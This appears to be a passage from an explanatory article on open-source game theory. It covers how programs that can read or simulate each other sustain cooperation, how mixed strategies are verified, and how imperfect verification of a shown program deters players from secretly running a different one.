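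Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout each of the other pirates' simulations. Each of the others then has at most a 3/4 chance of seeing it defect, and one may see it when the other doesn't. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases and averages 13 in the rest, for an overall average of 10.75. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed the 10 it would get by cooperating.

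Cooper and colleagues prove that full cooperation can't be an equilibrium here if programs learn about each other only through simulation, as long as a player can't make the others loop forever by changing its moves. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium for programs that compare texts, since both other pirates are certain to notice a changed text. Nobody has determined exactly which payoffs simulation can achieve without a shared list.

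The same programs can also verify a mixed strategy. Suppose player 1 has 3 dollars and can either keep them or send them to player 2, which doubles them to 6. Player 2 then returns either 2 or 4 dollars, and has promised to return each amount about half the time. Oesterheld's original program simulates one move, and a return of 2 dollars doesn't show whether player 2 is mixing as promised or always returns 2. In the newer version, player 2 follows a fixed pattern, such as 2, 4, 2, 4, according to its count. Its actual move is still unpredictable because the count is random, but player 1 can compare the simulated moves with the pattern and keep the money if any doesn't match.

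In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace the program's text with a list of numerical settings. Each player's move depends on both players' settings, and each player gradually adjusts its settings to raise its own payoff. In symmetric games with two players and two moves, they calculate how strongly a player's settings must affect the other player's move before this selfish adjustment leads towards cooperation instead of defection.

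### Is this the program that will run?

These results assume that the program a player shows is the one it will run, but a player could show its opponent the copy program and secretly run one that always defects. Tennenholtz's players submit their programs to a shared computer, so they have to trust that computer to run what it receives and trust somebody to carry out the moves it selects. Kalai and colleagues concede that their devices are mathematical constructions that may not be "natural" in real life.

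Some players come closer to meeting the assumption than others. Oesterheld told Filan that individual people have no source code to show, but that institutions are partly transparent. A government has laws and a constitution, and a policy of never negotiating with terrorists works rather like a line of code. A charity that let an AI system divide its donations could publish the system's code. Cooper and colleagues also mention smart contracts, programs that run on a public blockchain, where anyone can inspect them.

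Imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a player shows the copy program but runs a defector, and the opponent has probability v of finding out before it moves. The player gets 1 if the opponent finds out and 5 if it doesn't, for an average of 5 − 4v. This is no better than the 3 from cooperating if v is at least 1/2. A greater temptation to cheat requires a higher chance of detection. If defecting against a cooperator gave 101 instead of 5, v would have to be at least 0.98.

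Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, agree that full transparency is "a strong descriptive assumption". In their model, a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. The players are in an ordinary program game if this distribution always identifies the opponent's actual program, and effectively back in the original game if it reveals nothing. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common over time.

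Some players have good reason to reveal nothing. In Oesterheld's example, firms that trade by algorithm don't want to show competitors how their programs work, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. In Wald's game, a player that showed its program would tell its opponent which number to beat.
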